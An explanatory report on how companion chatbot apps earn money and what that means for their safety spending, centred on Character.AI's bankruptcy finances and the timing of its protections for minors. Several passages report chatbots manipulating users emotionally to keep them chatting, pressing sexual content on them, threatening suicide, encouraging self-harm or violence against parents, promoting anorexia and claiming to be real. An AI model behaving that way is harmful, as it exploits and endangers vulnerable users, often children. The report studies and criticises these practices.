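# How companion chatbot companies make money, and what that does to their spending on safety

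## How companion apps earn money and what safety costs them

A companion app's main product is conversation with an artificial character, which the company presents as a friend, a partner or a fictional person. Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz are among the best known. Each runs on a large language model, the same kind of software that ChatGPT uses. The company adds a written personality, stored facts about the user and humanlike touches. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these touches have included typing indicators, pauses and the occasional "um" at Character.AI.

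Companion apps differ from general assistants mainly in how a visit ends. People bring ChatGPT a task and leave when they have their answer, but a friendship has no such end point. Usage figures are consistent with this difference. In *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) estimated from web traffic that visitors to sites mixing friendship, romance and advice stayed about six minutes at a time and came back 16 times a month. People who used general assistants for company stayed under two minutes and came back nine times a month. As that second group shows, the two kinds of product overlap. The same study estimated that companion-like use made up between 3.4% and 39.8% of all use of general assistants, a wide range that mostly reflects how little anyone outside the companies knows.

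Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in minutes, messages or sessions. Retention is the share of users who still use it after a given time.

Companion app companies took on safety costs because some conversations with their chatbots went very badly. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) recounts the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in which a Character.AI chatbot allegedly played a key role, and the case of a man whom Chai's chatbot reportedly encouraged to end his life. Companies can pay for moderation (detecting and blocking prohibited characters, messages or replies), age assurance (estimating or verifying a user's age) and crisis handling (how the product responds when a user shows signs of suicide risk, self-harm or another emergency). How much they choose to spend depends at least partly on where their income comes from.

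### The size of the market

Appfigures, a firm that estimates app-store sales, counted 337 companion apps that were active and earning money in mid-2025, 128 of them new that year. By July 2025, users had downloaded companion apps 220 million times and spent $221 million in them, or about a dollar per download, according to a TechCrunch story reprinted by BusinessGhana (2025). Spending per download rose from $0.52 in 2024 to $1.18 in 2025. Users spent $82 million in the first half of 2025, 64% more than in the first half of 2024.

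Most developers earn very little of this, because the top tenth of the apps took 89% of the revenue. If that share holds for the lifetime total, the other 300 or so apps have earned about $24 million, or an average of roughly $80,000 each since launch, which is less than the cost of employing one American software engineer for a year.

These estimates have large gaps. They cover what users spent through Apple's and Google's stores but exclude web platforms, as Landes (2025) notes in *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream*. That omission matters more for companion apps than for most categories. Moore and Zhao (2025), in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, place both Character.AI and JanitorAI, another companion service, among the most visited AI sites on the web, and store estimates miss anything users pay on a website. They also exclude advertising revenue, which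 at Character.AI had reached $2.5 million a month by 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. Appfigures also left out apps that had failed and disappeared from the stores. The firm publishes some estimates before the stores take their fee and others after it, as in *How Big is Character AI, the Companion App That's Getting Sued*, so anyone comparing two of its numbers has to check which kind each one is.

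Even the download count depends on which apps are included. The advertising trade site PPC Land reported that the ad-quality firm Deepsee.io found 1,464 companion listings on Google Play alone in July 2026, with about 610 million downloads in total. A year's growth explains some of the gap with Appfigures. The rest probably comes from a difference in definition, because Deepsee.io also counted apps that earn nothing. The $221 million is best read as an outdated minimum, since Rijo puts the revenue of romantic and adult apps alone, in the first half of 2026, at about twice what Appfigures had counted for the whole category a year before.

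### Three kinds of income

Companion apps are usually freemium, with a free basic product and paid extras. Well under 5% of users subscribe, according to Deepsee.io figures reported in PPC Land. The companies earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) argue in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that all three models benefit when users stay longer. That seems roughly right, but it leaves out what longer stays cost the companies.

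A chatbot company pays for processor time on every reply, while a social network can serve another hour of scrolling for almost nothing. Generating replies makes up most of the chatbot company's compute cost, which also includes training its models. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) links Character.ai's October 2026 bankruptcy to costs that rise with each conversation.

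A company that charges a flat monthly subscription earns nothing extra when a subscriber sends more messages, but it pays to generate each reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subscriber pays $10 a month and each reply costs the company a tenth of a cent. Someone who sends 20 messages a day costs 60 cents a month to serve. Someone who sends 500 a day costs $15, so the company loses $5 a month on that subscriber. The most profitable subscribers are those who keep renewing but use the app lightly. A safety measure that shortens sessions without making anyone cancel, such as a reminder to take a break, can therefore save a subscription business money.

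In a subscription business, the pressure is to turn free users into paying ones. RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2026*, using payment data from over 115,000 apps of all kinds, reports that freemium apps turn 2.1% of downloads into paying subscribers within 35 days, against 10.7% for apps that require payment up front. Companion companies work hard to get users to subscribe. Rauh and colleagues recorded scripted walk-throughs of five popular apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) and annotated every design that seemed to benefit the company at the user's expense. Linky gives out its daily reward on the subscription screen, so users see the prices each day. Paradot tells users that the character is forming memories of them, then shows an upgrade offer to anyone who tries to read those memories.

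Companion apps that carry advertising earn money each time they show an ad, so they have a reason to encourage longer or more frequent sessions. HiWaifu plays an unskippable full-screen video ad each time a user opens a chat. This rewards opening chats more than prolonging them, and when a user closes a chat, HiWaifu prompts them to start another with a similar character. Extra free chat is profitable only if the ads in it bring in more than the replies cost. Advertisers also worry about where their brands appear. Deepsee.io tells its clients to treat companion apps as high-risk, and EMARKETER's *AI companions present big potential—but bigger risks—to advertisers* makes a similar point. A company that wants better-paying advertisers therefore has some reason to remove objectionable content. It is hard to tell how strong that reason is, because the company can always run lower-paying ads from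 less selective advertisers.

With in-app purchases, a company profits from finding the few users who will spend a lot. All five of the apps that Rauh and colleagues examined sell a virtual currency, which users spend on items for the character or on more and better generated content. Linky also sells random draws of cards of varying rarity, which the researchers class as gambling. In Replika, the character expresses pleasure when the user buys something for it. Unlike a flat subscription, these purchases protect the company from the cost of heavy use, because the heaviest users pay for what they use. Thrad, an advertising vendor with its own product to promote, makes this argument for credits but concedes that people use a product less when they are keeping track of their usage.

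In *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, Moore (2026) found that the top 10% of American spenders on consumer AI account for roughly half of the spending in card data. Those people mostly buy coding, productivity and creative tools, so the figure does not apply directly to companion apps. Still, companies that sell virtual gifts and card draws probably expect some customers to spend much more than others. If a few users do provide much of the income, a spending cap or a warning about dependence would affect those users most.

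### Margin and lifetime value

A little arithmetic shows what is at stake when a safety measure makes people leave. For an average user in a given month:

monthly margin = revenue − (compute + payroll + marketing), all per user

Payroll and marketing are totals that the company spreads over its users, while compute grows with each user's messages. The second quantity is lifetime value, what a user brings in over the whole time he or she stays:

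lifetime value ≈ monthly margin ÷ share of users who leave each month

The division works because of how long people stay on average. If a tenth of the users leave every month, a new user can expect to stay 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 months. (Formally, the company collects the margin *m* in the first month, *m*(1 − *c*) in the second, *m*(1 − *c*)² in the third and so on, where *c* is the share leaving, and that series adds up to *m*/*c*.)

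In an invented example, a subscriber pays $10 a month. The company spends $4 of that on compute, $2 on payroll and $1 on marketing, which leaves a margin of $3. If 10% of subscribers leave each month, each is worth $3 ÷ 0.10 = $30. The company then introduces a stricter filter on sexual content, which some subscribers dislike, and the share leaving each month rises to 12%. Each subscriber is now worth $3 ÷ 0.12 = $25. The filter has cost the company $5 per subscriber, a sixth of the original value, not including the cost of building it. To return to $30, the company would have to raise its monthly margin from $3.00 to $3.60.

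Real subscribers leave faster than that. RevenueCat found that AI apps earn 41% more per payer than other apps but lose their subscribers 30% faster. In its data, only 6.1% of monthly subscriptions to AI apps last a year, against 9.5% for other apps, according to Blogshop's *AI-powered Apps Can Make Money, But Struggle With Long-term Retention*. If subscribers left at a steady rate, that would mean losing about 21% each month, though the rate probably isn't steady, since people tend to quit early. At 21%, the same two-point rise lowers the subscriber's value from about $14.30 to about $13, a loss of less than a tenth. These figures cover AI apps of every kind. A companion app with unusually loyal users would be closer to the invented case, so the apps with the most attached users have the most to lose from a measure that drives some of them away.

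When the margin is below zero, the formula gives a loss that grows the longer a user stays. A free user who chats for hours and sees few ads, for example, may cost more each month than he or she brings in. By the formula, a company loses nothing by turning such a user away, but it may hesitate to do so if its investors judge it by how many people use the app.

### What counts as safety investment

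Safety investment here means the money and staff a company devotes to preventing harm to users, plus the revenue it gives up for that purpose.

A companion app company's direct spending on safety includes hiring moderators and training or renting classifiers, which are programs that score each message for prohibited content. The company may also pay an outside firm to check users' ages, and it needs people to write and test how the app responds when a user mentions suicide. Some of these costs grow with use, such as the computing needed to run a classifier on every message, but much of the work costs the same whether the app has a hundred thousand users or twenty million.

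The revenue a company gives up for safety is harder to see because its accounts don't record it. A company that blocks minors loses their subscriptions and ad views. One that refuses sexual content loses the users who came for it, and one that breaks up long sessions loses what it would have earned in the remaining minutes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes small apps, many built by lone developers, that try to attract people whom stricter platforms have turned away. The cautious company therefore bears the whole loss, and the harm it meant to prevent may still happen on another app.

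Declaring an app suitable only for adults costs a developer almost nothing upfront, but it reduces potential revenue by shrinking the audience. Deepsee.io found that 60% of 4,346 companion apps had ratings that left them open to minors. Of the 252 apps that had changed their rating on Apple's store at some point, 132 had loosened it and 120 had tightened it. An age gate that asks for a date of birth is cheap to build and also loses little revenue, because a child can enter a different year. Qian and colleagues read the policies of 16 popular companion platforms and judged age verification weak at 15 of them. A company can therefore have low spending on age assurance either because its system is efficient or because the system turns almost nobody away.

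Fixed costs weigh more on a small company because it has fewer users to spread them over. If a competent safety team costs $3 million a year (another invented figure), a company with 20 million users spends 15 cents per user per year. A company with 200,000 users spends $15, or $1.25 a month, which is about two-fifths of the $3 margin in the example above. When Character.AI appointed a new head of trust and safety in 2024, Appfigures called such hires "a moat" that would keep smaller companies out of the business. That prediction was at best half right, because small companies kept entering the market, and Appfigures later counted 128 new apps in 2025. The app stores accept apps even from developers who can't afford a safety team, such as one whose app has earned $80,000 in its lifetime.

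### Three expectations

There are at least three stories about how all this should affect safety, and they predict different things.

One argument is that income from engagement discourages safety, because measures that protect users tend to shorten or interrupt their use. The best evidence so far comes from De Freitas and colleagues, who studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each of six apps. At the five commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, pleading, teasers or other emotional pressure to keep the user there. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, did so. Flourish is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose goes beyond profit.

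The researchers then tested the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Those who got a neutral goodbye stayed another 16 seconds on average, and those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds. People stayed out of curiosity, or out of anger at the more aggressive messages, rather than because they were enjoying themselves.

This shows that apps commonly pressure users who try to leave and that the pressure works, at least once, but not that the source of income explains it. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising at the time, and they had the highest, second-highest and lowest rates of the five (59%, 57% and 13.5%), with Replika and Character.AI in between. Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in purpose as well as legal form. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) has the same problem. Chen and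 Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. The chatbots coaxed users to keep talking and pressed unwanted sexual content on them, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker interpret this behavior in light of the companies' profit motive, but a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might well produce a pleading lover without anyone at the company asking for one. Settling the question would require knowing what the company trained the model to do and how it responded when it found out about the behavior.

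Safety might instead increase revenue, because users stay with products they trust. In the invented example, a measure that cut the monthly share of leavers from 10% to 8% would raise a subscriber's value from $30 to $37.50. AI apps lose subscribers quickly, so the potential gain should be large. De Freitas and colleagues also tested a version of this idea. They showed 1,137 people a goodbye exchange from a fictional app and asked them to rate their intention to quit from 0 to 100. A neutral reply scored 46. A reply in which the character grabbed the user's arm scored 74, and "I exist solely for you" scored 70. The curiosity hook, which had held people longest in the earlier experiment, scored 43, about the same as the neutral reply. These results call for some caution because they are stated intentions about an app that nobody was using. They suggest that users punish a company for manipulation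 they notice but not for subtler manipulation, in which case the need to keep users' trust would prevent little beyond the crudest practices.

The remaining possibility is that safety spending depends less on how a company earns money than on whether it earns enough. According to Rijo, Character.AI was losing about $8 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy, and a company in that state may cut or postpone safety work whatever it sells. Sacra, a research firm that serves investors, describes the gap between such a company and its large rivals in *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat*. Meta can add characters to Instagram and WhatsApp to give people another reason to open the apps, and the characters don't have to make money themselves. An independent companion company has to pay for every reply with revenue from its own users and advertisers.

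The expectations are hard to separate because they can all be partly true, but they lead to some different predictions that can be checked. If income from engagement is the obstacle to safety, companies should add protections mainly when a lawsuit, a regulator or an app store forces them to, and should most resist protections that would affect their heaviest users. If trust is profitable, some companies should tighten their rules unprompted and keep their subscribers afterwards. If companies lack the money for safety, then OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, which can fund chatbots from other income or investors' capital, should protect people who use them for companionship noticeably better than Chai or Replika does.

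## Character.AI: what it earned and what it spent

Most companion chatbot companies are private and rarely publish accounts. Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, had to disclose some of its finances when it filed on October 12, 2026 for Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure under which a company keeps operating while it reorganises or finds a buyer. The court papers contain enough detail to estimate roughly how much each user brought in and cost and, more crudely, how much the company paid its safety staff.

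### The founders and the Google deal

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to start Character.AI. (This De Freitas is not the one who studied chatbot farewells.) They opened it to the public in 2022 as a site where anyone could write a character for other people to talk to. In 2023, investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put in $150 million and valued the company at $1 billion, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). The company had little revenue and was training its own large models. At the rate it spent on compute in 2024, $150 million would have lasted 11 months.

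In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed the company's technology for a reported $2.7 billion. McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, describes this as an unusual way of "acquiring" a start-up, since Google never bought the company. Much of the money went to shareholders. Character Technologies kept the app, its users and the cost of serving them, but lost the people who had led the work on its models. The price is therefore a poor guide to how much the remaining company could afford to spend, including on safety.

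### What the chief executive told the court

The main source for the company's finances is a sworn declaration that its chief executive, Colin Adams, signed on October 13, 2026 (Document 18 in case 26-11603). Adams was new to the job, and Disney had hired his predecessor before the filing. Adams is also a senior managing director at Areté Partners, the company's proposed financial adviser. Because his figures are sworn, they are better evidence than anything the company had told reporters. But he was trying to persuade a judge to approve a quick sale, so he had some reason to present the losses as irreversible and the audience as worth buying.

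According to Rijo, who gives the fullest account of the declaration, monthly subscription revenue rose from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Adams attributed the increase to "increased marketing and other efforts". The subscription cost about $10 a month when the company introduced it in 2023. At that price, $2.8 million a month means about 280,000 subscribers, roughly twice the 139,000 that PPC Land had reported in December 2024.

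Character.AI began showing ads in its app in mid-2025. Monthly advertising revenue grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025, the first full month, to about $2.5 million in August 2026. In March 2026, the company agreed on new revenue-sharing terms with a large advertising provider that Adams did not name. Total revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, the most the company ever earned in a month. Subscriptions and advertising account for all of it, so the in-app purchases introduced in early 2026 either brought in very little or are included in the subscription figure.

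Character.AI's revenue was modest for such a well-known app. According to PYMNTS, companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier. Character.AI's best month, including web revenue, brought in about a tenth of that quarter's monthly average of $50 million.

The spending figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's reporting on the declaration. Character.AI spent an average of $13.8 million a month on compute in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. From January to August 2026 it spent about $7 million a month on compute ($56.1 million in total) and about $2.5 million a month on salaries and benefits ($19.7 million in total). As of August it was losing $8–9 million a month, which the company described as an improvement.

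These add up to a compute bill of about $342 million for the 32 months from January 2024. Even if Character.AI had earned its record $5.3 million in each of those months, it would have taken in $170 million, about half its compute bill. The gap is larger than the 2023 investment. Presumably some of Google's money covered it.

### Revenue and cost per user

Adams put the number of monthly active users at about 12 million. The figures below are monthly totals divided by that number. Revenue and loss are for August 2026, while compute and payroll are averages for January to August. "Other costs" is the remainder and would include marketing, lawyers and rent.

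| | Per month | Per monthly user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $2.8 million | $0.23 |
| Advertising | $2.5 million | $0.21 |
| **All revenue** | **$5.3 million** | **$0.44** |
| Compute | $7.0 million | $0.58 |
| Payroll | $2.5 million | $0.21 |
| Other costs | $3.8–4.8 million | $0.32–0.40 |
| **Operating loss** | **$8–9 million** | **$0.67–0.75** |

The average user brought in 44 cents a month and cost 58 cents in compute. The margin in the lifetime value formula was therefore negative even before salaries.

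A subscriber paying $10 a month could use ten times the average amount of compute, about $5.80 worth, and still leave the company a few dollars. The loss came from the roughly 98% of users who didn't subscribe. To cover it with subscriptions alone, Character.AI would have needed about 850,000 more subscribers, raising the share of users who paid from a little over 2% to around 9%. RevenueCat's conversion figures for freemium apps suggest this was unrealistic.

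The user count is the least certain number here. The company had earlier claimed more than 20 million monthly users, and state attorneys general were still citing that figure in a notice to the bankruptcy court on October 14, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). With 20 million users, revenue per user would be 27 cents, compute 35 cents and payroll 12 cents. The proportions are the same with either count, so compute still cost more than users brought in.

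The lower count may partly reflect the company's October 2025 decision to remove under-18s from open-ended chat. Rijo notes that Adams did not say whether he was counting users from before or after that change. Adams also referred to "tens of millions" of users elsewhere in the declaration, which makes sense only if he meant everyone with an account. Another filing put current and past users at about 163 million. If 12 million of them were still active, about 93% of the people who had tried the app had stopped using it or were using it less than once a month.

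Adams also claimed that active users spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on Character.AI, which is hard to reconcile with outside estimates. Qian and colleagues' web-traffic figures imply about an hour and a half per visitor per *month*. Their estimate covers a different set of products and leaves out mobile apps, where the heaviest use may well take place, but the gap is still very large. The two-hour average may apply only to days on which a person opened the app, or only to people who use it daily, since a seller has reason to choose the most flattering measure.

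### Cheaper models, fewer staff and more advertising

The company had been trying to reduce its losses for some time. Adams described how it stopped developing its own large models and instead began further training open-weight models, which anyone can download. This avoids the most expensive stage of training, which another company has already paid for. Character.AI also moved the work of generating replies to cheaper processors and employed fewer people.

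Character.AI's monthly compute spending fell by about half between 2024 and 2026, from $13.8 million to $7 million. The saving of $6.8 million a month was larger than the company's revenue in its best month.

It isn't clear how much of this saving came from greater efficiency. If Character.AI had 20 million monthly users in 2025, it was spending 50 cents a month on compute for each of them, against 58 cents in 2026. On those numbers, the bill fell only because the company had fewer users. But the two user counts may not measure the same thing, and the users who stayed may have been the ones who chatted most, so the comparison is only a reason to be cautious about the company's account of its savings.

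The staff numbers are also puzzling. The company told *Wired* in 2025 that it had 70 employees, but *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026) cites court motions that put the number at 86 full-time employees at the end of September 2026. Either Character.AI hired after the *Wired* interview and then cut back, or most of the reduction came earlier, around the time the founders left. Some of the reduction came from resignations, since many employees quit because they "began questioning Character's long-term viability", as Adams put it.

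Koebler calls the period "enshittification", a critics' term for making a product worse to get more money out of it, and concludes that it did not work. That is correct as a judgement on the company's survival, but the changes did narrow the loss. The switch of models also matters for safety, because how a character responds to a child or to someone in crisis depends partly on the underlying model. A company that replaces the model has to test those responses again, and Character.AI was switching models while cutting staff.

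Advertising changed what the company gained from long conversations, but perhaps less than one would expect. In August 2026 the ads brought in $2.5 million, about 36% of an average month's compute bill. They could have covered the cost of free users' chats only if subscribers and model training together accounted for almost two-thirds of the compute. That is unlikely, because only about one user in 40 was a subscriber. If every user had chatted every day for Adams's average of two hours, an hour of chat would have cost about one cent in compute and brought in about a third of a cent in advertising.

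Character.AI probably lost money on most of its free conversations, and a limit on free chat time might have reduced its losses. But a company that has reserved its processors for the month pays nothing extra for another hour of chat until they are full, so in the short run any ad revenue from that hour helps. Long sessions also had value beyond monthly revenue, because Character.AI could cite them to advertisers, investors and eventually bidders as evidence that people loved the product.

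That second kind of value must have dominated in the early years. Before mid-2025 Character.AI had almost no advertising business, and its subscriptions in January 2024 brought in about 4% of that year's average monthly compute bill. The best-known lawsuit arose from the death of a 14-year-old in February 2024. Income from ads and teenagers' subscriptions was so small that it can hardly have discouraged the company from protecting teenagers at that time. Growth is a more likely motive, because a company that lives on investors' money has to show them many users who keep coming back, and teenagers counted towards that total whether or not they paid. This is an inference from the accounts, not direct evidence of what the founders were thinking.

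### What the safety staff cost

Character.AI did not publish a safety budget, so any estimate has to start from staff numbers. In the *Wired* interview, the company said more than 10 of its 70 employees worked on trust and safety, the industry's name for preventing abuse and harm on a platform. One-seventh of the 2026 payroll is about $0.35 million a month, or $4.2 million a year. That is 5% of what the company spent on compute, or about three cents per user per month.

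The estimate applies a staff share from 2025 to a payroll from 2026, and the company changed a good deal in between. It also assumes that safety staff earned as much as everyone else. The payroll averages around $340,000 a year for each of the 86 employees, but highly paid machine-learning engineers probably raise that average, so the seventh of the staff who worked on safety may have cost well under a seventh of the payroll.

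The court papers provide a partial check. According to Rijo, Character.AI had 18 employees left after Disney hired most of its workforce, and six of them worked on the safety team. Disney may have hired other safety staff, so the team had at least six members before then. Six out of 86 employees is 7%, or about $0.17 million a month. If the team had kept its one-seventh share as the company grew, it would have had 12 members. A range of $0.17 million to $0.35 million a month seems reasonable for salaries.

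The salary estimate leaves out other safety costs, including contract moderators and any outside firm that checked users' ages. The cost of running classifiers on messages is presumably part of the compute bill. Neither figure includes the revenue Character.AI gave up by removing minors, though that loss didn't stop total revenue from peaking the following August. If total direct safety costs were three times the salary estimate, the company would have been spending about $1 million a month on safety, or 15% of what it spent on compute.

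Even at that level, safety was a minor cause of the losses. Dismissing the entire safety team would have reduced the monthly loss by about 4%, and doubling it would have cost as much as a day and a half of compute. This suggests that Character.AI could have afforded more safety staff while it still had investors' money to spend, although, like its other spending, they would have added slightly to its losses. Protections that drove users away would have been the expensive ones, because the company's valuation depended on its users.

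### Lawsuits or losses

Character.AI explained its failure differently to its users and to the court. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), its notice to users, cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* attributes the same phrase to the chief executive. In its court filings, the company put costs first, saying that the field had "proven to be costly to develop and grow" and that these costs, together with possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators, had left it short of cash. Adams went further in the declaration, writing that "at all times, Character has struggled with profitability". Koebler likewise reports that, by the company's own account, legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but the business was unsustainable even without them.

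The accounts support the second explanation. Even if Character.AI had faced no lawsuits or regulators and had paid only for compute and staff, it would still have lost about $4.2 million a month, given August's revenue and the average costs for 2026. August's compute bill may have been somewhat below the 2026 average, but it would have had to be $4.2 million, or 60%, below it for the company to break even, even without other expenses.

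In January 2024, Character.AI was earning $0.6 million a month from subscriptions, while compute cost it $13.8 million a month that year. The first family to sue over a child's death did so that October. Rijo found that insurers later paid reimbursements for certain settlements into the company's main bank account, though the amounts aren't in the filings.

A better argument for blaming the lawsuits is that they cut off the company's funding. Plenty of AI companies lose more than Character.AI did and survive because investors keep funding them. According to Rijo, Adams told the court that the lawsuits and regulators had scared investors away. This is plausible, since few funds want to buy into a company when nobody knows what it may owe to the families of teenagers who died.

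Investors' money might also have made a difference, because the business was improving. Average monthly compute spending fell by about $3 million between 2025 and 2026, and monthly advertising revenue rose by $2 million in the 13 months to August 2026. If Character.AI's monthly loss had kept shrinking by $5 million a year, the company would have broken even after about 20 months and lost roughly $85 million before then. It needed an investor to cover those losses and didn't have one. When it filed for bankruptcy, it had about $59.4 million in the bank, enough for seven months at August's rate of loss, and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

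That projection is generous, because a company can switch to open-weight models only once and advertising revenue rarely keeps growing at its first-year pace. The founders had left, employees were leaving, and users could find similar characters on many other apps, which gave investors further reasons to stay away. The lawsuits probably affected when Character.AI ran out of options more than whether it would. Koebler contrasts Character.AI with its larger rivals, which can raise new money or draw on other income. Families and regulators have also pursued some of those rivals over chatbots, but a company with that kind of funding can settle a lawsuit and keep operating.

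## Character.AI: when it added protections, and why

Character.AI's safety announcements line up closely with the lawsuits against it, though lawsuits don't explain most of its losses. The company announced four main sets of protections between October 2024 and October 2025. The fullest dated list is in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from the state's suit against the company and its founders. Kentucky's lawyers wanted to show that the company had done too little too late, but they took the dates and descriptions from its own blog posts, so the sequence is probably reliable.

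| Event | What Character.AI announced next | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024: Megan Garcia sues over her son's death | October 22, 2024: suicide-prevention pop-up, revised disclaimers, a notice after an hour's use, model changes for minors | Same day |
| December 9, 2024: two Texas families sue | December 12, 2024: separate model for minors, limits on which characters they can see | 3 days |
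| December 2024: the company promises parental controls | March 25, 2025: activity reports for parents | 3 months |
| Mid-September 2025: three more families sue | October 29, 2025: end of open-ended chat for under-18s, new age checks | 6 weeks |

### Two deaths before the first announcement

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. Sewell Setzer III, Garcia's 14-year-old son, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. Their families allege that characters drew both children into sexual and romantic conversations and drew them away from the people around them. Setzer was paying for a subscription. Peralta told a character in October 2023 that she was going to write a suicide letter. According to Kentucky's summary of a *60 Minutes* broadcast, she mentioned her intention 55 times, and the app never alerted her parents or sought help.

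No court has decided whether the chatbots caused either death. But software that looks for explicit statements like Peralta's is among the easier protections to build. Character.AI announced it 11 months after she died. The company may not have known about her at the time, since her parents did not sue until September 2025.

### Pop-ups, a separate model and reports to parents

The October 2024 pop-up appears when a user types certain phrases about suicide or self-harm, and gives the details of a crisis line. It doesn't contact anyone, and the user can dismiss it and carry on chatting. The hourly notice shows users how long they have been on the app but doesn't stop them either. The company also revised the disclaimer on every chat to remind users that the character is not a real person. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates products for children, found that characters could contradict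 this by insisting that they were real.

These measures cost little to build and probably drove away few users. The December changes went further. Two Texas families had sued three days earlier. One alleged that chatbots had encouraged an autistic 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested he could kill his parents for limiting his screen time (Bloomberg Government, *Autistic Teen's Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder*, 2024). The Texas Attorney General also opened investigations that month into how Character.AI and fourteen other companies treated minors.

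Character.AI now ran two versions of its model. Accounts with a declared age under 18 used a version tuned to produce less sensitive or suggestive material, and adults kept the ordinary one. Minors could no longer publish their own characters, and the company planned to show them only characters that its trust and safety team had reviewed. A team that size seems unlikely to have reviewed many. Ten people each checking one character a minute, full time, would get through about 1.25 million a year, and by August 2025 the app reportedly had more than 100 million. Either software did most of the reviewing or minors lost access to nearly all the characters.

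Character.AI chose to put a stronger disclaimer on characters that called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors rather than remove them. This kept the users who came for those characters.

The March 2025 tool, Parental Insights, showed parents their child's average daily time on the app, the child's top characters and the time spent with each. It did not show the chats themselves. Journalists quickly found that a child could stop the reports by changing the email address on the account.

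A child could avoid all of these protections by entering an earlier birth year. The protections also sometimes failed children who gave their real age. In November 2024, between the first two sets of changes, a reporter whose account listed an age of 16 talked to a character that promoted anorexia and recommended severe dieting. A warning appeared only after the harmful advice, and the conversation continued.

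### Garcia's case and the May 2025 ruling

Garcia argued that Character.AI was a defective product. Under American product liability law, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm if its product's design is unreasonably dangerous or if it fails to warn customers of a risk. She claimed the company had designed characters to seem human and to hold a child's attention, without adequate safeguards. This argument has the advantage of focusing the court on choices the company made about the app, rather than on the content of any one message. In her Senate testimony (2025), Garcia named some of these choices, including a memory feature that she said "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". She also sued the founders and Google.

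Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment free speech grounds. According to AEI, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, the company made two main arguments. The first was that courts had repeatedly dismissed negligence and product liability claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The second was that users have a right to receive speech, which a court would violate if it ordered the company to change how its characters talk.

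On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case proceed. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused Setzer's death. She allowed the product liability claims to continue where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression in the chats. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct. The claims against Google also survived.

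Her ruling on speech was narrower than much of the commentary implied. An Associated Press report republished by Middle Tennessee State University quotes her as "not prepared" to hold that chatbot output is speech "at this stage". Futurism reported that she thought the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She did not hold that the output *isn't* speech, and the company could have argued the point again later in the case. She also let the company assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' "speech", which is slightly odd because that right would be of little use if the output turned out not to be speech. The title of the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), makes the ruling sound final.

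Free-speech advocates objected even to the judge's narrow ruling. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the campaign group FIRE calls her analysis "cursory" and says that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong. In June, the company asked for permission to appeal immediately on the question of users' rights, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025).

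The critics have a reasonable point about the chats, since the First Amendment would almost certainly protect a novel with the same dialogue. Their argument is weaker when the complaint is that the app has no age check or doesn't respond when a child writes about suicide. Spending on safety could fix both problems, and the ruling meant that a company might have to pay damages for not fixing them.

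The decision also made further suits more attractive. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicted that lawyers would bring more cases because of it, but warned that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope. Four months later, three more families sued Character.AI, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Peralta's parents were among them. The same month, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, ordered the company to answer questions about its chatbots.

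### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

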